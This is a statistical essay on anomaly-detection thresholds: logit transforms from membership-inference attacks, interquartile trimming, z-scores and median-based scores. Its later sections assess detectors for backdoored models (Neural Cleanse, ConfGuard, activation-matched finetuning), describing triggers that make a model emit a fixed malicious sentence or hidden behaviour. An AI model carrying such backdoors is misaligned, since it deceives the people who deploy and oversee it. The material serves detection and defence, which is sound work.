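Privacy researchers adopted the logit for a problem much like threshold-setting. *Membership inference* is the attempt to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, but how much confidence is unusual varies by example. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) therefore trained up to 256 substitute models, called shadow models, for most of their tests. In the simpler version of their attack, none of these models had trained on the example being tested, so the probabilities they gave its correct label served as a clean baseline for that example.

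Carlini and colleagues wanted a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and 256 values are too few to find the threshold for that rate by counting. A fitted Gaussian gives a threshold for any rate if the values are close to Gaussian. The probabilities were not, because they clustered near 1 for typical examples and near 0 for unusual ones. Their negative logarithms, the usual training loss, were not Gaussian either, but the logits were approximately Gaussian.

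Switching from the loss to the logit improved detection much more in one version of the attack than in the other. In the version without shadow models trained on the example, the attack subtracted the shadow models' average from the target model's value and applied one threshold to the difference. The logit raised the share of training examples detected from 1.3 to 4.7 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and fitting a Gaussian as well did not raise it further. In the version that also used shadow models trained on the example, the logit alone raised detection only from 1.7 to 1.9 per cent, and the Gaussian fit then raised it to 5.6. So part of the logit's benefit did not depend on fitting a Gaussian, and probably came from making differences from the average more comparable between examples.

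If p is extremely close to 1, a computer may round 1 − p to zero. Carlini and colleagues got more stable results by replacing 1 − p with the sum of the probabilities of all the other labels and adding a tiny constant inside each logarithm.

Researchers still use the logit for this purpose. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) gives the same justification, that the logit is approximately Gaussian and the raw confidence is not. But an approximately Gaussian shape does not guarantee the error rate. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) set thresholds using only the shadow models, and the actual false-positive rates on the target model deviated from the nominal ones. Differences between the shadow models and the target could cause this even if every distribution were exactly Gaussian.

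The shape can also change from model to model. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) reports that losses on examples outside the training data have a heavier tail in some models and are more symmetric in others. A transform that worked for one model therefore needs checking again on the next one.

An engineer can also leave the scores untransformed and fit a distribution that suits their shape. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, lists the exponential and Gamma distributions for the loss and the Beta distribution, which is defined between 0 and 1, for the confidence. When only a few values are available to estimate the variance, one of his methods replaces the Gaussian for the logits with a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails allow for error in that estimate.

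### When no transform helps

Taking logs or logits of the scores can move separate peaks but cannot merge them. Suppose that 90 per cent of prompts are prose, with Gaussian scores around 10, and 10 per cent are code, with Gaussian scores around 16, each with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled scores have a mean of 10.6 and a standard deviation of 2.06, so the three-standard-deviation threshold is 16.8. It flags 22 per cent of the code and practically none of the prose. The overall rate is 2.2 per cent, about 16 times the nominal 0.135 per cent. Separate thresholds for prose and code solve the problem if the detector can distinguish them.

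A transform cannot separate tied scores. If 30 per cent of clean outputs score exactly 0, they all get the same transformed value, so the spike remains.

A tail that comes from a different process than the bulk is the hardest case to notice. Suppose 99 per cent of clean scores follow the running example and the other 1 per cent, perhaps outputs full of web addresses, are lognormal with a log-mean of 3 instead of 0. A histogram of the logs would look almost perfectly Gaussian. But the three-standard-deviation rule on the logs would flag 0.51 per cent of clean items, nearly four times the nominal rate, and most of these false alarms would come from that 1 per cent.

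Replacing each score with the Gaussian value of the same rank can, in principle, make any continuous distribution Gaussian. But this transform uses only the ranks of the baseline scores, so it adds no information about the tail.

A transform that always turns a higher score into a higher value preserves the ranking of the scores. Brännvall notes that confidence, loss and logit are all such transforms of the same signal, with the direction reversed for the loss. This explains why the logit barely helped the most basic attack that Carlini and colleagues tried, which applies a single threshold to every example. Detection rose from 0.0 to 0.1 per cent, presumably because of rounding.

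Percentile rules depend only on ranks, so they give the same threshold on either scale. In the running example, exponentiating the 99th percentile of the logs gives 10.2 again. Some membership attacks use percentiles to avoid assuming a shape for the scores. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes one that trains a regression model to predict the required percentile for each input directly. Rules that measure distances, such as z-scores and those based on the interquartile range, change with the scale, so an engineer has to choose the scale before applying them.

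## Removing outliers from the baseline with the interquartile rule

The usual rule for trimming a baseline is one that the statistician John Tukey published in 1977 for drawing box plots. With Q1 and Q3 as the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, it treats a score as an outlier if it lies

below Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or above Q3 + 1.5 × IQR

Tukey called these limits the inner fences. He also drew outer fences at 3 × IQR and called anything beyond them "far out" (Lin, Zhang and Tong, 2025, *When Tukey meets Chauvenet*). A box plot shows the values beyond the fences as separate points for someone to look at, whereas trimming deletes them.

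### What the rule removes

The quartiles of a standard Gaussian are −0.6745 and 0.6745, so the IQR is 1.349 and the upper fence is 0.6745 + 1.5 × 1.349 = 2.698. About 0.35 per cent of a Gaussian lies above the upper fence and another 0.35 per cent below the lower one, for a total of 0.7 per cent. When Lin and colleagues drew about 50,000 Gaussian values, the rule wrongly marked 355 of them as outliers.

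In the running example, the quartiles are exp(−0.6745) = 0.509 and exp(0.6745) = 1.963. The IQR is 1.454, so the upper fence is 1.963 + 1.5 × 1.454 = 4.14. The lower fence is −1.67, which no score can reach. The logarithm of the upper fence is 1.42. Because the logarithms of the clean scores are standard Gaussian, the rule removes 7.8 per cent of the clean scores, all from the top. This is eleven times the share it would remove from Gaussian scores.

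The rule goes wrong because it estimates the length of the tail from the width of the middle half of the data. This works for a Gaussian, where that width determines the tail. The rule also fails on milder shapes than the running example. Lin and colleagues drew 50,000 values from a chi-square distribution with eight degrees of freedom (the case of eight Gaussian measurements). Tukey's rule marked 1,102 of them (2.2 per cent) as outliers, although the sample contained no contamination. It marked 1,104 in a sample from a symmetric distribution with heavy tails (Student's t with eight degrees of freedom).

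Taking logarithms first avoids most of this problem in the running example. The logs are Gaussian, so the rule removes 0.7 per cent of them, half from each end. The upper fence is at exp(2.698) = 14.9 on the original scale.

### What trimming does to the threshold

Suppose an engineer trims the raw scores at 4.14 and then uses the mean plus three standard deviations as the threshold. For lognormal scores like these, the average of the scores raised to the power t, counting only scores below a cut-off c, is

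exp(t²/2) × Φ(ln c − t) / Φ(ln c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian below z. With ln c = 1.4215, the calculation goes as follows.

- The share of scores kept is Φ(1.4215) = 0.922.
- The mean of the kept scores (t = 1) is 1.649 × 0.663 / 0.922 = 1.19, down from 1.65.
- Their average square (t = 2) is 7.389 × 0.2815 / 0.9224 = 2.255. Subtracting the squared mean, 1.406, leaves a variance of 0.849, so the standard deviation is 0.92, down from 2.16.
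- The threshold is 1.186 + 3 × 0.921 = 3.95, down from 8.13.

The trimmed baseline gives a threshold of 3.95, which flags 8.5 per cent of fresh clean items. The same rule on the untrimmed baseline flags 1.8 per cent. If the scores were Gaussian, it would flag 0.135 per cent, so the false-positive rate is 13 times the expected rate without trimming and 63 times with it. Trimming lowers the standard deviation much more than the mean, because squaring the deviations gives the largest scores most of the weight.

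A percentile of the trimmed baseline does no better. If trimming removes a share r of the clean scores, all from the top, then the q-th quantile of what remains has a realised false-positive rate of

r + (1 − r)(1 − q)

In the trimmed running example, the "99th percentile" threshold is 3.90 instead of 10.2, and it flags 0.0776 + 0.9224 × 0.01 = 8.7 per cent of scores. A stricter percentile hardly helps, since the 99.9th still flags 7.9 per cent. No percentile of the trimmed scores can flag less than r, because every percentile lies below the fence and scores above the fence keep arriving.

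Trimming does little harm when the scores are Gaussian. If the engineer takes logs before trimming, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean of the logs flags 0.18 per cent of clean items instead of 0.135 per cent, and a threshold at the 99th percentile flags 1.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

### Contamination and genuine extremes

Trimming is useful because baselines contain items that don't belong there, such as absurd scores from a parsing fault, test traffic from a security team, or an attack nobody noticed. Even a few such items can raise the threshold considerably. If 0.5 per cent of the baseline consists of undetected anomalies that score 50, and the rest follows the running example, the 99th percentile rises from 10.2 to 13.1 and the mean plus three standard deviations rises from 8.1 to 14.0. A later anomaly that scores 12 would exceed both clean thresholds but falls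 below both contaminated ones.

Tukey's rule would remove the anomalous items that score 50, but also 7.8 per cent of the clean items, or about 15 clean items for each anomaly. Because the rule uses only the scores, it cannot separate these clean items from the anomalies.

In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured both sides of this trade-off. They used ordinary photographs as the clean items and took the outliers from six other image collections, including handwritten digits and house numbers. They mixed a known share of outliers into the baseline and set the threshold from the ranks of the baseline scores, with a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The table gives the actual false-positive rates, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

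| Treatment of the baseline | 1% outliers | 3% outliers | 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Highest scores deleted unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Only confirmed outliers deleted | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Leaving the outliers in kept false alarms below the target but reduced detections. The detector caught about half as many anomalies with 5 per cent contamination as with a perfectly clean baseline, and about 86 per cent as many with 1 per cent contamination.

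In the unchecked deletion, Bashari and colleagues removed exactly as many items as there were outliers in the baseline, a number nobody knows in practice. The false-positive rate still rose to 3.6 per cent in the worst case, which implies that roughly half of the deleted items were ordinary photographs. An interquartile rule doesn't use the number of outliers and could easily delete more items. The experiment used images, not language-model outputs, but the mechanism depends only on how far the scores of clean items and outliers overlap.

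Contamination can make a threshold too high or too low. Bashari and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate stays below the target when outliers tend to score higher than clean items, and note that it can rise above the target when they score lower. Trimming the highest scores cannot fix the baseline in the second case, because the outliers are somewhere in the middle.

### Masking, swamping and repeated trimming

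The interquartile rule has one advantage over rules that use the mean and standard deviation, in that it is less prone to *masking*, in which large outliers inflate both statistics and can hide themselves and each other.

Lin and colleagues give an example with nine values. Seven come from a standard Gaussian and lie between −1.94 and 1.74, and the other two are both 100. The mean is 22.1 and the standard deviation 44.2, so each value of 100 is only 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. Chauvenet's criterion, a rule from 1863 that rejects values too far from the mean for the sample size, has a limit of 1.915 standard deviations for nine values and rejects nothing. The quartiles are −0.854 and 1.741, and Tukey's upper fence is at 5.6, so the interquartile rule flags both values of 100. Outliers have little effect on the quartiles as long as they make up no more than a quarter of the data.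 Beyond that, the upper quartile itself may be an outlier.

*Swamping* is the opposite error, in which bad items make good ones look like outliers. Suppose a logging fault repeatedly writes a score of exactly 1, until the copies make up 60 per cent of the baseline, and the rest follows the running example. Half of the genuine scores lie below 1, so the copies occupy everything from the 20th to the 80th percentile. Both quartiles are then 1 and the IQR is 0, which puts both fences at 1, so the rule deletes every genuine score and keeps the copies. A milder version could happen with a model that returns the same canned refusal to many prompts.

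Masking is also the usual argument for *repeated trimming*. Removing the largest outliers may reveal smaller ones, so the engineer recomputes the fences and trims again until no scores lie outside them. On a skewed baseline, each pass removes clean scores, which narrows the IQR and lowers the next fence. In the running example, the total removed grows from 7.8 per cent after one pass to 11.0 after two and 12.5 after three, and settles at 14.0 per cent with the fence at 2.94. A threshold set at the 99th percentile of the remaining scores flags 14.9 per cent of new clean items.

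Other repeated rules can discard far more clean scores. In a bachelor's thesis, *Comparison of Outlier Detection Algorithms on String Data*, Maus (2025) removed every item whose anomaly score exceeded a multiple of the mean score, then recomputed the mean and repeated the process until no item exceeded the limit. On 1,000 consecutive error-free dates, multiples of 2, 3 and 5 removed nothing, but a multiple of 1.5 removed some good dates. When he replaced ten of the dates with errors, the multiple of 1.5 found all ten and removed no good dates. The rule evidently suited his scores, which must have been tightly bunched. On the running example, the same procedure with a multiple of 2 would discard 44 per cent of the clean scores before stopping.

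### Wider fences

The obvious repair is to replace 1.5 with a larger multiplier. With 1.5, a clean Gaussian sample of 300 has about an 88 per cent chance of containing at least one value outside the fences. In 1987, Hoaglin and Iglewicz proposed a multiplier that reduces this chance to 5 per cent. According to Lin and colleagues, it is close to 2.2 for samples of up to 300. The Python library datatest uses 2.2 as its default and cites Hoaglin and Iglewicz's paper, as datatest's *How to Check for Outliers* explains.

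The derivation assumes Gaussian data, however. In the running example, a multiplier of 2.2 puts the upper fence at 5.16 and still removes 5.0 per cent of the clean scores. Lin and colleagues' own proposal has the same limitation. Their multiplier grows with the sample size n,

k = Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.25/n) / 1.35 − 0.5

so that a clean Gaussian sample loses half an observation on average, however large it is. For 1,000 scores k is 2.08, which would remove 5.4 per cent of the running example. They also offer a version for other distributions, which marked only 2 of the 50,000 chi-square values, but the user has to know the type of distribution. An engineer who knew that could calculate the threshold directly and would have little need for fences.

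Hubert and Vandervieren took a different approach in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions* (2008). They measure the skewness of the data and move the fences accordingly. Their measure is the *medcouple*. For every pair of scores with one value a below the median M and one value b above it, compute

((b − M) − (M − a)) / (b − a)

and take the median of the results. It lies between −1 and 1, is 0 for symmetric data and is positive when the longer tail is on the right. Since it is a median, a few extreme scores barely affect it. For a medcouple MC of 0 or more, the fences are

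Q1 − 1.5 × exp(−4 MC) × IQR and Q3 + 1.5 × exp(3 MC) × IQR

With MC = 0 these are Tukey's fences again. *RobPy* (2024), a Python package for robust statistics, includes an implementation.

The medcouple of the running example is about 0.40, which moves the upper fence from 4.14 to 9.2 and reduces the share of clean scores removed from the top to 1.3 per cent. The lower fence moves up to 0.07 and removes another 0.3 per cent, though losing the lowest scores hardly affects an upper threshold.

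That is a large improvement, but the total of 1.7 per cent is still more than twice the method's target of 0.7 per cent. Hubert and Vandervieren chose the constants 4 and 3 by simulating many skewed distributions and looking for fences that leave 0.7 per cent of clean data outside. *Outlier identification for skewed and/or heavy-tailed unimodal multivariate distributions* (Verardi and Vermandele, 2016) notes that these simulations covered only medcouples below 0.6, and that the method does not account for how heavy the tail is. The running example's medcouple is within that range, so its heavy tail is the more likely reason for the excess. Anyone who wants a different share would have to repeat the simulations to find new constants.

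The next table compares these fences on the running example. The last two columns show the share of new clean items flagged by each threshold computed from the trimmed baseline.

| Trimming rule | Upper fence | Removed from the top | Mean + 3 standard deviations | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Tukey, 1.5 × IQR | 4.14 | 7.8% | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| Hoaglin and Iglewicz, 2.2 × IQR | 5.16 | 5.0% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
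| Tukey's outer fence, 3 × IQR | 6.32 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Adjusted for skewness | 9.2 | 1.3% | 3.8% | 2.3% |

Every form of trimming makes both thresholds worse than leaving the baseline untrimmed. This is inevitable here because the running example has no contamination to remove. A better fence reduces the harm but does not eliminate it.

### Deleting for a recorded cause

It is safer to use the fence to choose which items a person should read. In a baseline of 1,000 scores like the running example, about 78 items score above Tukey's upper fence, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. The reader deletes an item only after finding a reason other than its score, such as a truncated log entry, the wrong model version or a hidden instruction in the prompt, and records that reason.

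This is essentially the method behind the last row of Bashari and colleagues' results. They labelled the 50 highest-scoring items in the baseline and removed only those that were outliers. With 5 per cent contamination, this recovered about 91 per cent of the detections that a clean baseline would have given, and the false-positive rate stayed below the target. When they instead labelled 50 items at random and used only the clean ones as the baseline, the detector flagged nothing, because at most 50 scores remained, too few to support a threshold at 1 per cent.

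The proof that the false-positive rate stays approximately on target requires the number of labelled items to be at most the target rate times one more than the baseline size. For a target of 1 per cent and 5,000 baseline scores, that allows 50 labels. In one of the experiments, the method still worked with more labels than this.

A recorded cause must also be one that won't recur among the clean items in live traffic. If the engineer deletes truncated outputs from the baseline and the service keeps producing them, the detector will flag them. The team may want that, but truncation is then one of the anomalies it is looking for, and reviewers should expect to see it.

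Another option is to estimate the centre and spread from trimmed data, so that a few extreme values can't distort them, and then take the threshold from the scores of a separate, untrimmed set of clean items. In the running example, the 99th percentile of the untrimmed scores is still 10.2, which is 9.8 trimmed standard deviations above the trimmed mean. For a single number, this method changes only the units of the threshold. It is more useful for a score such as the Mahalanobis distance, where outliers in the fitting data can distort the covariance matrix and change which items look unusual. The median and the median absolute deviation, covered in the next section, resist outliers without deleting any data.

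### When to trim

An extreme score belongs in the baseline if ordinary use of the system could produce it again, and should be removed if it is a logging error or a confirmed anomaly. When nobody can tell, it is usually better to keep the score, because contamination tends to reduce detections without pushing the false-positive rate above its target. The exception is when contamination may exceed the target false-positive rate, which justifies paying for more labels. For example, if the target is 1 per cent and high-scoring anomalies make up 3 per cent of the baseline, those anomalies alone can push the threshold above nearly all clean scores.

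If a team has already trimmed its baseline, a realised false-positive rate well above the nominal rate and close to the share of scores removed is a sign that trimming deleted valid scores. In the running example, trimming removed 7.8 per cent of scores, and the trimmed thresholds flag 8.5 and 8.7 per cent of clean items. If the deleted scores had been errors that do not recur, new clean items would rarely score that high.

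Trimming the fresh items in the same way would hide the problem. When test scores are also trimmed at 4.14, the trimmed 99th percentile flags exactly the target 1 per cent. A quick check that needs no new data is to put the deleted scores back and count how many scores in the whole baseline exceed the threshold. If the count is far above the target, someone needs to read the deleted items before the threshold is used.

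## Setting the threshold by z-score or median-based score

Once a team has decided what belongs in the baseline, the simplest way to get a threshold is to count standard deviations. The z-score of an item is

z = (x − x̄) / s

where x is the item's score, x̄ the mean of the n clean scores and s their standard deviation, with n − 1 as the divisor under the square root. Flagging every item with a z-score above 3 is the same as setting the threshold at x̄ + 3s. The usual cut-offs are 2 and 3. A Gaussian has 2.3 per cent of its values above the first and 0.135 per cent above the second. (The more familiar 5 and 0.3 per cent count both tails, but only high scores matter here.)

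The z-score rule needs only a mean and a standard deviation, which can be calculated from 20 clean scores. That is too few to find the top 0.135 per cent by counting, so z-scores are most tempting when the baseline is small. If the scores are skewed, however, the rule flags the wrong share of clean items at any sample size. In the running example, a cut-off of 3 flags 1.8 per cent of clean items instead of 0.135 per cent, as the next section explains, and trimming the baseline first makes this worse. A small baseline causes two further errors, even if the scores are exactly Gaussian.

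### Items scored against their own baseline

*How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993), a booklet for quality-control engineers, gives an example with ten values: 2.1, 2.1, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.6, 8.2 and 8.3. The last two are obvious outliers, but masking keeps their z-scores down to 1.87 and 1.91.

Even a single outlier inflates the standard deviation that it is measured against, which puts a ceiling on its z-score. Take n − 1 scores of 0 and a single score of n. The mean is 1, the squared distances from it add up to n(n − 1), and the standard deviation is therefore √n. The z-score of the odd one out is

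(n − 1) / √n

and no other set of n scores can produce a higher one. The ceiling is 1.79 for 5 scores, 2.85 for 10, 3.02 for 11 and 4.25 for 20. With ten scores or fewer, a cut-off of 3 can never flag anything. Software that divides by n instead of n − 1 raises the ceiling for ten scores to exactly 3, which still does not exceed the cut-off.

Several outliers lower the maximum z-score further. If k of the n scores are equally extreme and the rest are identical, each outlier has a z-score of √((n − k)(n − 1)/(nk)). For two outliers in ten, that is 1.90. When outliers make up a tenth of the baseline, their z-score is just under 3 however large the baseline is. No set of scores, whatever its shape, can have more than 10 per cent of its members over three standard deviations above its own mean.

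None of this affects a monitor that compares new outputs with a fixed baseline, because a new item has no influence on the mean or the standard deviation. It does affect anyone who searches a batch for its own outliers, such as the layers of one model or the labels of one classifier. One solution is to score each item against the others only. Another is Grubbs' test, which lowers the cut-off to suit the sample size. The limit for the largest z-score in either direction is

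((n − 1) / √n) × √( t² / (n − 2 + t²) )

where t is the value that a Student-t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/(2n), and α is the accepted chance of a false alarm in the whole sample. With α at 5 per cent, the limit is 2.29 for ten scores and 2.71 for twenty.

NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* restricts the test to approximately normal data with a single outlier. The ten values above contain two, and the test finds neither because the largest z-score, 1.91, is below the limit of 2.29. For several outliers, NIST describes a generalised version that removes the most extreme value, recomputes the z-scores and repeats this up to a preset number of times. Once 8.3 is removed, 8.2 has a z-score of 2.65 against a limit of 2.22 for nine scores, and the generalised test declares both values outliers.

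### New items and small baselines

A new item escapes the ceiling but meets the second error. The rule treats x̄ and s as the true mean and standard deviation, although both are estimates. If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the difference between a new score and x̄ has a variance of σ²(1 + 1/n), where the 1/n comes from the error in x̄. Allowing for the error in s as well, the quantity

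(x − x̄) / ( s √(1 + 1/n) )

follows a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 20 and a cut-off of 3, the relevant value is 3/√1.05 = 2.93. A Student-t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom exceeds it 0.43 per cent of the time, about three times the nominal 0.135 per cent.

To correct the threshold, replace the 3 with a larger multiplier:

threshold = x̄ + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

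Here t is the value that a Student-t variable exceeds with the target probability. For a target of 0.135 per cent and 20 scores, t is 3.45 and the multiplier is 3.45 × 1.025 = 3.53.

| Clean scores in the baseline | New clean items with z above 3 | Multiplier that gives 0.135% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94% | 4.29 |
| 20 | 0.43% | 3.53 |
| 50 | 0.23% | 3.19 |
| 200 | 0.16% | 3.05 |

These rates are averages over all the baselines a team might collect, and the rate from any single baseline can be far from the average. With 20 scores, the three-standard-deviation threshold typically falls between 2.4 and 3.5 true standard deviations above the true mean. A threshold at the low end flags 0.8 per cent of clean items, and one at the high end flags 0.02 per cent. The correction brings the average rate to its target, but a team still does not know whether its own baseline has set the threshold too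 low or too high.

### The median-based score

The mean and the standard deviation have a *breakdown point* of zero, which means that a single sufficiently extreme value can move them as far as you like. The median holds out until nearly half the data are bad. So does the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their own median. Iglewicz and Hoaglin therefore put these two in place of the mean and standard deviation:

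modified z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

They flag anything beyond 3.5. (They write the same formula with 0.6745, which is 1/1.4826, on top.)

For the ten values above, the median is 2.45. The distances from it, in increasing order, are 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 5.75 and 5.85, so the median absolute deviation is 0.15. The value 8.3 has a modified z-score of 5.85/(1.4826 × 0.15) = 26.3, and 8.2 has one of 25.9. The most extreme score among the other eight values is −1.57.

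The constant 1.4826 turns the median absolute deviation into an estimate of the standard deviation, but only for Gaussian data. By definition, half of the scores lie within one median absolute deviation d of the median. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ this means

Φ(d/σ) − Φ(−d/σ) = 0.5

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard Gaussian below z. By symmetry Φ(d/σ) = 0.75, so d/σ = 0.6745 and σ = 1.4826 d. Other shapes need other constants. It is 1.15 for scores spread evenly over an interval, 2.08 for an exponential distribution and 3.61 for the running example.

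The cut-off of 3.5 also rests on Gaussian data. Iglewicz and Hoaglin simulated 10,000 Gaussian samples of each of three sizes to find the cut-offs that gave chosen false-alarm rates. A 5 per cent rate required a cut-off of 4.19 for samples of ten values, 3.78 for twenty and 3.60 for forty, while a 10 per cent rate required 3.41, 3.26 and 3.22. (They describe the rates as shares of observations, but the numbers only make sense as shares of samples with at least one flag.) A cut-off of 3.5 therefore raises a false alarm in 5 to 10 per cent of clean samples of these sizes. They recommend it for picking out values to investigate, which is reasonable at that error rate.

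They are less careful in a second example, a set of ten values in which 0.76 and 2.34 have modified z-scores of −4.72 and 25.73. They call both outliers. The evidence is overwhelming for 2.34 but weaker for 0.76, because in their own simulations between 2.5 and 5 per cent of clean samples of ten contain a score as extreme as 4.72.

The median absolute deviation resists outliers, but if the scores are Gaussian, it needs about 2.7 times as many scores as the standard deviation does to estimate the spread equally well. It also fails when more than half the scores are identical, for example when the score counts banned words and most outputs contain none. The median absolute deviation is then 0, and the formula divides by zero.

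### Resistance to contamination does not repair skew

In the running example, the median is 1 and the median absolute deviation is 0.599. Multiplying the deviation by 1.4826 gives 0.888, so the threshold is 1 + 3.5 × 0.888 = 4.11. This flags 7.9 per cent of clean items. A Gaussian has 0.023 per cent of its values more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the actual false-positive rate is about 340 times the nominal one. The threshold is close to Tukey's upper fence of 4.14 and is too low for the same reason.

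Even with the milder skew of exponential scores, the same rule flags 4.1 per cent of clean items. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that lognormal data typically appear to contain outliers if one assumes they are normal, and their own rule has this problem too.

A better constant would not fix the median-based rule. With 3.61 in place of 1.4826, the threshold for the running example is 8.6 and the rule still flags 1.6 per cent of scores. Another possible fix is to measure the spread only among the scores above the median. Their median distance from the median is 0.963, so with the original constant the threshold rises to 6.0 and the rule flags 3.7 per cent.

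Taking logarithms first works much better. The next table shows the percentage of new clean items that each of three rules flags in the running example, first with a clean baseline and then with one in which 5 per cent of the items are undetected anomalies with a score of 50.

| Rule | Threshold, clean baseline | Clean items flagged | Threshold, 5% anomalies | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
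| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 8.1 | 1.8% | 36.3 | 0.016% |
| Median-based, cut-off 3.5 | 4.1 | 7.9% | 4.5 | 6.6% |
| Median-based on logarithms, cut-off 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.023% | 44.4 | 0.007% |

Contamination more than quadruples the z-score threshold, so an anomaly that scores 20 would now go undetected. The median-based threshold barely moves, but it was already wrong before contamination. On the logarithms of the scores, which are Gaussian, the same rule achieves its nominal rate exactly on the clean baseline, and even the contaminated threshold stays below the anomalies' score of 50.

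### An anomaly index over a classifier's labels

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) was an early use of median-based scores in AI security. It looks for backdoors in image classifiers. A backdoored classifier might identify any face as Bill Gates if a small sticker appears in the picture. For each label, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to nearly all images of other things. A label with a backdoor should need an unusually small patch, since the attacker has already built a shortcut to it. The anomaly index is the distance of a label's patch size from the median patch size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The method treats a label as infected if its patch is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

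Neural Cleanse states that a data point with an index above 2 "has > 95% probability of being an outlier", and that an index above 3 indicates a probability above 99.7 per cent that the model is infected. In a Gaussian distribution, 5 per cent of clean values lie beyond two standard deviations, and the paper treats this figure as the chance that a flagged label is clean. That chance also depends on how common backdoors are.

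Nor does the 5 per cent apply to a whole model, because every label gets its own chance to raise a false alarm. Their smallest classifier recognises the ten handwritten digits. If the patch sizes are independent and Gaussian, each clean label has a 2.28 per cent chance of falling below the lower cut-off, and a clean model has a

1 − 0.9772¹⁰ = 21 per cent

chance of at least one flag. For their traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels, the figure is 63 per cent. Errors in the median and the median absolute deviation should push the figure for ten labels higher still. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations, a cut-off of 3.41 raised a false alarm in 10 per cent of samples of ten, about 15 times as often as it would with an exactly known median and spread.

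In the tests, all the clean models stayed below 2, including a face classifier with 1,283 labels, where a Gaussian tail predicts about 29 flags. In the infected version of that classifier, the rule flagged 23 clean labels along with the infected one. Wang and colleagues argue that those 23 do little harm, because such labels are easier to attack than the rest and the paper's repair method fixes them too. This is a reasonable argument for inspecting the flagged labels, but it does not support the 95 per cent figure.

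The clean models probably did better than the Gaussian prediction because of the shape of the lower tail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that patch sizes are non-negative and asymmetric, and cite later work for the claim that the median absolute deviation also works for asymmetric distributions. It still resists outliers there, but the error rate for a cut-off of 2 no longer holds. With right-skewed sizes, a rule that flags small values can fail to flag anything. If patch sizes had the shape of the running example, a patch of size zero would have an index of only 1/0.888 = 1.13, so no backdoor could reach 2. The sizes in the experiments were evidently less skewed, since the index exceeded 3 in all six infected models.

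### Perplexity z-scores in practice

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a z-score in one of the baselines for its own detector, which looks for backdoors that make a language model answer a triggered prompt with a fixed malicious sentence. The baseline computed perplexities with GPT-2, took their mean and standard deviation from a clean data set, and flagged any text with a z-score above 3.

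This rule has a nominal false-positive rate of 0.135 per cent. The realised rates below are averages over five attacks on a Llama model.

| Data set | Clean items flagged | Backdoored items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 53.0% | 88.9% |
| UltraChat (open-ended conversations) | 15.0% | 54.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 63.4% | 89.8% |

Skew in the perplexities cannot explain false-positive rates this high. As shown above, at most 10 per cent of any set of scores can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and even the lowest average in the table is higher than that. Unless the baseline was very small, the test texts must have come from a different distribution than the clean texts used to compute the mean and standard deviation. Short multiple-choice questions, for instance, would have quite different perplexities from ordinary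 prose. The false-positive rate on SIQA also ranged from 32 per cent with one attack to 97 per cent with another, so either the clean test texts or the baseline must have changed between attacks.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence about perplexity as a score, because it tests only one threshold, which was badly placed for the traffic. The paper's proposed detector uses a fixed rule instead of a z-score, flagging an output when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. It flagged between 1.7 and 7.8 per cent of clean items on the same three data sets. A fairer test would set both methods to the same false-positive rate on clean examples from each data set and compare how many backdoored items they catch.

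### Very large z-scores

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) present a method that produces z-scores so large that they look like proof of hidden behaviour. To examine a suspect model, they train a second model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the second model learns only the suspect's ordinary behaviour. On a new prompt, a large difference between the two models' activations suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

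Two scores measure the difference between the two sets of activations. One is the straight-line distance between them, summed over the layers. The other is the cosine distance, which compares only their directions. For either score, the z-score of a group of prompts is the group's average score minus the mean for benign prompts, divided by the standard deviation for benign prompts.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Changing only the distance measure, from straight-line to cosine, raised the z-score of the trigger prompts from 40 to 204.

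The z-score of 204 is due as much to the small spread of the benign scores as to the size of the distance. Haselhorst and colleagues also scored 518 groups of ten everyday prompts, whose cosine distances had a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.00038. A z-score of 204 therefore corresponds to a distance of about 0.08, or 47 times the benign mean. That is a large difference, but if the benign standard deviation had been twice as large, the same distance would have had a z-score of 102.

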